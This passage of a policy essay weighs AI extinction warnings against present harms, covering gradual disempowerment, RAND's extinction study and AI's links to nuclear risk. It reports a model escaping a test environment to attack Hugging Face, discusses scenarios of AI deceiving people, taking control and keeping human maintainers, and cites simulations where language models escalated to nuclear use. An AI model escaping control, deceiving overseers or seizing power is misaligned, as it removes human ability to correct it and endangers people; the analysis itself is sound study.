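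Khlaaf starts from the safety engineering principle that small failures can combine into catastrophic ones. Nuclear regulators therefore check every component of a plant, down to the concrete, even though no single one could cause a disaster. Operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. As an example of how small failures matter, Khlaaf cites the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, to which a tiny software fault contributed.

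She reasons that a company which believed its product was as dangerous as a reactor would want this rigour for the systems it already sells. Altman had proposed licences for the most capable models, much as regulators license reactors. But he also said that the European Union's AI Act would over-regulate, that OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk, and that the company would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the last remark within days. OpenAI's founders had also written that an international agency should focus on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries.

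Khlaaf opposes the licensing that Altman proposes. She argues that AI runs on the same chips and code as other software, so a general licensing scheme would be too broad and would reserve basic tools for a privileged few. She would instead apply existing nuclear safety methods to the hardware, software and data in high-risk uses of AI.

The inconsistency she found is evidence about the companies, not about whether AI is dangerous. Her point about compounding failures applies to faults within one connected system, and no obvious chain of events leads from a false face match to the loss of control over a superintelligence. She is more persuasive when she argues that developers who can't trace or prevent today's failures are unlikely to manage larger ones. People who fear extinction agree, and Stuart Russell similarly complains that developers do not understand what they are building.

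The companies' positions have shifted since 2023. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory testing of powerful models and a government power to block or reverse their release, modelled on the American aviation regulator (Insurance Business, *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*). That is much closer to what Khlaaf asked for. Other proposals leave more to the industry. Google DeepMind and Anthropic want security risks to be handled through fast-changing industry practices developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Hassabis has suggested a self-regulatory body. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as saying he understands the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but insists on a clear path away from them.

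The terms of a bill that Anthropic took to federal lawmakers in October 2026 support part of Khlaaf's case. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a *Politico* account of them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Wrongful arrests would not meet that test, however many there were. Khlaaf's complaint that AI companies separate future catastrophe from the harms of current products therefore still applies to Anthropic, although the charge that they resist all binding rules no longer does.

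AI's need for electricity has given companies a stake in nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms* that the American government is weakening reactor safety rules to serve the AI race. They defend two principles under attack: that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. In *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, the AI Now Institute adds that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, and that no safe process can shorten this to match the pace of AI.

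### Whether extinction warnings are publicity

Critics often accuse the companies not just of inconsistency but of using extinction warnings as advertising. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The industry certainly gave the story an audience but did not invent it, since MIRI's researchers and Nick Bostrom were writing about the danger years before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic.

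The accusation is weak as a claim about motives. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is critical of the industry, but he thinks the insiders who raised the alarm in September believe what they say. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. If extinction warnings were simply good advertising, one would expect more companies to use them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, instead urged people to concentrate on AI's current problems.

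Warnings can help a company even if they are sincere. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told *The Guardian* that the warnings let AI companies present themselves as the only ones able to solve problems they created. Scherer argues more broadly that once politicians accept that AI is about to transform everything, they consider only the policies that follow from that premise, which favours the industry. The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) found wide agreement that AI needs oversight, but little trust in the industry or in safety advocates from within it.

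Companies' spending would be better evidence than guesses about their motives. Kak's colleague Sarah Myers West says executives are cutting investment in basic security even as they warn about their technology. If she is right, either the executives do not believe their own warnings or competition keeps them from acting on those warnings. Either would be a reason for outside rules.

### The distraction argument

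The most common objection to extinction warnings is that they distract from present harms. It can be set out in four steps.

1. Public attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws some of each towards AI systems that do not yet exist.
3. What it draws would otherwise have gone to the harms of today's AI.
4. Talk of extinction therefore leaves people with less protection from those harms.

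Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defended the first step of this argument in a 2023 essay. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They noted that societies already spend little on deflecting asteroids because other problems are more pressing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so the argument doesn't come only from the industry's opponents.

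*Nature* took the same side in a June 2023 editorial, and the philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Managers overruled the engineers who asked for a delay, and seven people died. Price thinks a danger to eight billion people needs far less evidence to be taken seriously.

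Khlaaf would object that there is little evidence to consider. She told CNN in September 2026 that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she wants concrete evidence for the extinction scenarios. In any case, Price's rule only shows that the danger deserves some attention. Richards and colleagues accept that, but they oppose making the danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

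Most of the dispute is therefore about the third step. Attention to AI can grow, and someone who reads about extinction might start worrying about everything else AI does.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in a uniform style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

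Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the existential headlines, marked "clear" if it was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses at once and "unclear" if it wasn't.

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
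|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear (Study 1) | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear (Study 1) | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear (Study 2) | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate ones. In Study 2, worry about immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after correction. This is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3's figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, but a small one is possible. A more exact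 title for the paper would be "No consistent evidence of distraction".

Respondents also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Anyone who took extinction literally would presumably have rated its impact higher, so some respondents may have had something vaguer in mind.

Participants saw only a few headlines briefly, and years of coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, a person can rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, while a foundation that gives $10 million to one cause can't give the same money to another. An experiment on individuals cannot show how funders and legislatures make that choice.

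### What happened to money and laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the best analysis so far of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger of extinction. They reconstruct the argument from four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, and ask whether each one occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

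Critics say that talk of extinction drives hype and investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Critics also say that talk of extinction lets executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy in their own fields, usually by playing down risks.

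The evidence for the next charge, that companies steer discussion towards the future, is thin, since companies react quickly to present failures that embarrass them. Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Whistleblowers have also accused OpenAI of using staff agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which a company that wanted to cause alarm would have little reason to do. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risks, which is the reverse of the final charge, that politicians write laws for future AI and neglect the present.

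This analysis makes a good case that the problems critics describe have other causes, but a weaker one that the debate about extinction displaced no other laws, because nobody knows how many laws on bias or surveillance California would have passed without that debate. The last example is also out of date, since the state adopted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, in 2025.

Later pledges are further evidence that present harms have not lacked funders. In November 2023, five months after the *Nature* editorial, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including its effects on workers and democracy. In October 2025, another coalition of ten promised $500 million over five years. Some of this money may have come from existing budgets.

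Present harms also stayed on official agendas when alarm about extinction peaked in September 2026. The British human rights report appeared that month. On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI and human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. Kak, who dislikes the doomsday warnings, said the commotion had created an important opportunity for policy.

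The clearest evidence for the distraction argument comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Officials had limited staff and chose severe risks over discrimination, much as the argument predicts. They also kept some present harms in the institute's remit, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights blamed the government's failure to do enough about rights on a preoccupation with economic growth.

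Talk of extinction has therefore probably shaped what particular agencies and bills cover, but there is little sign that it has drawn policymakers' attention away from present harms in general. Hopes for economic growth seem to compete more strongly for that attention.

### Measures that would serve both concerns

One reply to the distraction argument is that the same measures often help with both kinds of danger. An example is the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, when one of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. People who fear loss of control regard the attack as a warning. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the model well short of the company's data. Both views could be right, and people who hold either one have reason to want the same security rules.

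Independent testing before release could check for both discrimination and hacking skill, though each needs its own tests. Compulsory incident reporting would let regulators see patterns in small failures, which they need in order to act on Khlaaf's argument about compounding. It is also what people who expect no second chance need most. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm of any size. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (nuclear-news, 2026), the writer Matt Stoller accepts that AI products may be existentially risky, but thinks ordinary negligence and fraud law can manage them if governments apply it to the powerful people who build them.

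The overlap is only partial. Richards and colleagues note that restrictions on publishing models make sense if the fear is that an AI system will escape control, but could hinder efforts to make AI transparent and prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing prejudice from training data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. The details of a law also affect which harms it covers. If companies had to report only incidents that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, they would not have to report an arrest like Robert Williams's. A law that covered only products already on sale would miss a model that escaped control during testing.

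## The view that damage to society could itself become an existential threat

Both sides of the argument over distraction assume that harm to society and danger to human survival are separate problems competing for attention. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's because hers were not "existentially serious". Some researchers reject that division because they think the harms AI does to work, trust and institutions could build up until civilisation collapses, or until people permanently lose their say in its future.

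### Catastrophes that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence escaping control, ends humanity or ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems society relies on, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

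Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated recordings have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices give hackers a way into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and governments that have lost public trust cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

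No single harm on that list would end civilisation, and a healthier world might simply repair the grids. The scenario still has a decisive moment, the blackout, but society becomes gradually more fragile before it, much as nuclear arsenals grew for decades while each new warhead added only a little to the danger.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks matters most for deciding where to intervene. Kasirzadeh favors central controls for decisive risks, like those used for nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for weaknesses that could bring down the whole banking system.

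The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from collapse to irreversible collapse. Civilisations have fallen before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, and global connections also helped to distribute vaccines. This is better evidence for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis that claims only a global catastrophe.

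### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for an outcome in which civilisation keeps running, and may even grow richer, but people no longer control it. In *Position*, a version of the argument written for a machine-learning conference, they attribute this outcome mainly to machines that outcompete people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

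The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of law and goodwill, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and enough public consent that these people keep cooperating. Customs and ideas survive only if people adopt them and pass them on.

AI weakens that need. Once machines do a job better and more cheaply, a company or ministry that keeps using people for it falls behind its rivals. No AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone for this to happen, so the argument does not depend on a sudden loss of control.

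Institutions would then drift away from human interests. In the economy, people would lose wages and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read, watch and believe. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them, but that check would disappear. In the state, officials would come to rely on AI to draft and apply the law, and would have less reason to consult the public.

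People usually expect that if the economy, the state or culture stops serving them, the others will make up for it. Kulveit calls this a shell game in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says automation will reduce people's economic power, listeners reply that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he says the state will depend less on people's labour and taxes, they reply that democratic culture will restrain it. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but all three systems weaken at once as they need people less.

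### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $70 billion from taxes on workers' wages and purchases. It spends $10 billion on schools, and better-educated workers later pay $12 billion more in tax. Even a cynical government would keep the schools open. It would also listen to workers, because a year-long strike by half of them would cost it $35 billion.

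Now suppose that AI takes over most work. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but only $10 billion of it depends on people working, and the rest comes from the companies that own the AI. If the return on schooling shrinks in the same proportion, the schools still cost $10 billion but bring in only about $1.7 billion. The strike would cost $5 billion, or 2.5% of revenue instead of 35%.

This government can afford schools more easily than before, but it has lost its financial reason to pay for them, and its workers have lost their best means of demanding them. Citizens can still vote, but the companies that supply 95% of the revenue can threaten to leave. Those companies also supply the software that voters use to follow politics and that officials use to write laws. If machines also do most of the policing, an unpopular government need not fear that its forces will refuse to fire on a crowd.

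Countries that depend on oil offer a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that rulers who don't need to tax people don't need to bargain with them. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one.

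Strong institutions can survive for at least some decades after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. That is encouraging, but an oil state still needs people for almost everything except revenue.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

An exploding bomb is a poor comparison for damage that builds up slowly. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, the Stanford researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is "more like nuclear winter than nuclear war".

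Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack were responding to the extinction statement of May 2023. They believe that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack repeats a simple picture from the early Cold War and ignores what people later learned about nuclear danger. A nuclear winter could starve people in countries that nobody had bombed, by disrupting the climate and the food supply. They think AI already disrupts societies in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation creates distrust and synthetic media undermine people's shared sense of reality.

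Their comparison shows that someone can take nuclear history seriously and still concentrate on societal harm. It also changes the remedy, because people who fear a cascade have reason to strengthen the systems it would spread through, as well as to prevent it. People who fear an explosion try to stop anyone from setting it off, or to get the weapon first. The essay warns that such all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race.

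The comparison with nuclear winter is inexact in two ways. First, a nuclear winter requires a nuclear war, so preventing the war prevents the winter, while the harms of AI have no single starting point. Second, scientists dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be, but they know that soot blocks sunlight. Nobody has established a comparable link between polarisation and the collapse of a civilisation.

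The Federation of American Scientists, founded in November 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, still works on nuclear risk and has come to a related position. In its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), Angela Kellett wrote that AI "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". Kellett began her career in nuclear non-proliferation and used to think first of nuclear weapons when she heard "existential risks". After an 18-month project on AI and global risk, she thinks more about how AI can multiply several dangers at once.

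The project's main report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could affect all three factors. It might help an attacker design a pathogen, make hospitals dependent on software that fails in unexpected ways, and leave officials less time to respond. If it raised each factor by half, the total risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5³), even though no single increase looked alarming. Nobody can measure these factors precisely enough to calculate the actual risk, so the formula is more useful as a reminder to look for interactions than as an estimate of danger.

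The Federation's claim is more modest than Kulveit's and easier to defend. It mostly concerns familiar catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which AI makes more likely or harder to contain. The Federation also takes seriously the possibility that powerful AI systems could themselves become a threat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, paid for the report. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, the Federation recommends resilience, but it adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

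### Whether societies would correct themselves

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit contain only feedback that makes things worse, with people doing very little as their institutions decay. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Professionals displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than weavers were. The United States, China and the European Union also govern AI so differently that a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

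This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But it exposes a gap, since both scenarios contain little about organised opposition. Kulveit and his co-authors do assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, but Jedlička finds that they barely develop the point.

Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside. He also describes a "social singularity", in which the mere expectation of superintelligence causes enough upheaval to redirect or stop AI's development. He accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that humanity's escape from earlier technological traps does not guarantee it will escape this one.

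Kulveit's argument suggests the reply that successful resistance in the past is a poor guide if AI removes the need for people, because resistance has worked best when people had something to withhold. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because studios still needed scripts, while the government crushed the machine-breakers with soldiers and hangings. However, people could bargain for lasting protections while employers and governments still need them, so much depends on whether they see the danger in time.

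Another objection, made in a set of critical notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that extreme concentration of power is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. The notes argue that people could lose their wages to machines without machines becoming owners, so income would go to the humans who owned the capital. It is also not obvious why the leaders of a few governments and AI companies, advised by truthful AI, would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of everyone, in a world where AI does what its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

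The objection applies to the imaginary state above, where somebody owns the companies that pay the $190 billion. It matters less to everyone else, who would have lost their influence either way. If a small group could keep such power forever, the result might still meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe.

According to the same notes, a gradual problem gives people time to respond, with better AI to help them. Kulveit answers that this AI would not be a neutral adviser working for each citizen, because powerful companies and governments would have built it, and weaker AI would already have changed what those institutions wanted. Whether he is right depends on whether trustworthy AI advice arrives before that change, which nobody knows.

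Some of this disagreement is about values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that well-aligned AI could govern better than people do, so refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would count the handover as a loss even if every decision improved.

### Whether anyone could test the argument

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because its early stages look like ordinary progress, and both rising prosperity and unrest are compatible with it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already ceded authority, and finds that the idea lacks a formal definition even for military AI. Kulveit and his co-authors say researchers still need to work out how to tell helpful assistance from harmful displacement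 and where the tipping points lie. Kasirzadeh also leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine.

Researchers have begun to measure the effect on individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The paper also describes how such cases could affect society. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. This has not been tested, and a study of conversations cannot show whether a government or an economy is drifting away from human values.

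Public finances might provide a better test. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue. If that share fell sharply as AI spread, the argument would look weaker if governments still paid for schools and respected elections, and stronger if public services and political rights soon shrank too.

### How far "existential" can stretch

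If every harm that might contribute to a collapse counts as existential, biased hiring and fake news qualify, and the word no longer helps set priorities. Such a broad definition could also give governments an excuse to claim emergency powers over ordinary politics. Kasirzadeh includes only "critically significant" social risks, but that limit is hard to apply without thresholds.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams meets neither condition. The citizens of a dictatorship may have no influence over their government, but dictatorships fall, often because soldiers or workers stop obeying. Gradual disempowerment would meet the test only if AI also made that kind of recovery impossible.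 Even then, deciding whether the test had been met would require agreement on which kinds of influence matter and whose influence counts.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) avoids the difficulty by treating accumulative risk as a separate kind that deserves as much attention as existential risk. The harm builds up through repeated everyday use, without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. This seems the better approach for most of the harms AI does today, since a government can have good reason to prevent them whether or not they could end civilisation.

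For the few harms that might become permanent, the priority would be to protect people's ability to reverse mistakes. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, states and companies, and subjecting all four to constitutional checks and balances. They designed the scheme for liberal democracies and leave open how it could work in a country whose government already faces few checks.

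## How deadly and how likely an AI catastrophe is beside nuclear war

The extinction statement of May 2023 listed AI alongside nuclear war without ranking the two. Ranking them requires comparing how many people each could kill and how likely each is. Researchers know far more about the deaths a nuclear war could cause than about those from an AI catastrophe, because nuclear weapons exist and physicists can calculate much of what they would do. Estimates of likelihood are poor for both dangers, and worse for AI.

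### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The best-known recent estimate comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. For each of six hypothetical nuclear wars, they assumed how much soot the burning cities would send high into the atmosphere. They used a climate model to estimate how much the soot would reduce warmth, sunlight and rain, and crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would be lost as a result. They then calculated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. Three of the six wars illustrate the range.

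| Imagined war | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Left without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest nuclear war, hunger would kill about fifteen times as many people as the explosions, but roughly a billion people would still have food.

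Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food with each other, so a world that shared its stocks would do better than the team estimated. The soot is the most disputed part. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory modelled the smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. Robock's group rejects that result. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence for each step from fires to famine and found large gaps. But a war between the United States and Russia would kill hundreds of millions of people even if the smoke didn't affect the climate, and famine could kill billions more.

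### RAND's attempt to find a way for AI to kill everyone

Nobody can do this kind of calculation for AI, because there is no physical quantity like soot to start from. The closest equivalent is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

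The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to. They also ignored any disaster that left survivors, including the collapse of civilisation. They looked at three routes to extinction.

Vermeer's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the methods it considered to cause human extinction. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but the team thinks some people would survive even if every warhead were fired. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

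The team could not decide whether an AI system could use pathogens to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so an AI system would have to find and kill them afterwards. The team considered this very hard but could not rule it out.

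The surprising threat was geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make it uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis. But the report also says it is unclear what AI would contribute, since people could in principle make the gases themselves.

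Vermeer thinks an AI system could cause extinction by any of these routes only if it had extinction as its objective, controlled the physical systems that do the killing, persuaded or deceived people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and kept running after the people who maintained it were dead. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits too much to give them up for a very uncertain danger, but supports safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for pandemics.

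Continuing to run without people looks like the hardest requirement for an AI to meet today, for the reasons Milton Mueller gave about electricity and spare parts. But the report's caveats make it less reassuring. An attacker could combine several methods, and a population that had collapsed once would be less able to survive the next disaster.

Critics have replied that the study has the order of events wrong. An AI system could take control first, which would require far fewer deaths than exterminating a humanity that was still fighting back. German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, killing roughly a thousand people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country's army surrendered within a day. The occupiers then murdered about 100,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands, and Dutch police and railway workers helped to deport them. An AI system that already governed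 people could likewise use their help. It would not need to hurry, and could keep its human maintainers until machines could replace them.

This seems right about the order of events. It also means that the risk depends entirely on whether AI could take control and keep it. That is the loss-of-control argument, which the RAND team did not examine. The critics also object that an AI much cleverer than people need not choose from three methods that people thought of. This objection is fair too, since nuclear winter went almost unnoticed for decades, but no study could answer it.

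Nuclear war could kill billions of people in a fairly well-understood way, but there is hardly any way it could kill everyone. Nobody has established how AI could do either, or found an upper limit on how many people it could kill.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

The two dangers overlap, because AI could help to start a nuclear war. AI is also arriving when the arrangements for managing nuclear weapons have weakened, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. China is enlarging its arsenal and France plans to do the same. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025.

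Hardly anyone expects a government to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons. An enemy could feed such a system false data, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. The article's strongest argument is that political leaders, especially dictators, are too vain to hand over the most important decision of their lives.

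AI could still make it more likely that a person gives the order. The article describes three ways.

- **Arms racing.** China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many. Leaders seem to think that trailing by that much in AI would mean losing everything, so each advance by a rival alarms them more.
- **Miscalculation.** A government can count an enemy's missiles but cannot measure how good its AI is. Fabricated images have already fooled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.
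- **Speed.** Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and decide what to do. Missiles that glide and manoeuvre with the help of AI get closer before anyone detects them, and could cut that to a few minutes.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association also sees a danger in how commanders might use AI's advice. People under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Kimball worries that commanders will pick from a list of options that software has drawn up, without thinking of one it left out. Keeping a person in the loop would not help much if that person had seen only the machine's version of events.

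In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, who studies security and technology, argue that better information might not solve the problem either. They draw on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants read that the United States could win a ground war with Iran, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million.

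Support for a nuclear strike was almost the same whether it would kill 100,000 people (31.6%) or 2 million (27.6%). Slovic calls this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings tend not to keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40%, because 100,000 deaths now looked like the moderate choice.

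All the casualty figures in the experiment were explicit, and nobody lied to the participants. An AI could therefore give leaders accurate figures and still leave them numb to what the figures meant, and the options it showed them could push them towards a strike. However, the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and no AI was involved. The experiment is good evidence about how people judge mass death. It is reasonable to infer that AI would make those judgements worse, but the experiment did not test this.

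### What the crisis simulations found

The most publicised evidence on AI and nuclear war comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

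Headlines said that AI had turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) uses that figure for nuclear threats. But *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. Both can be true, since a game includes nuclear use even if only one side fires.

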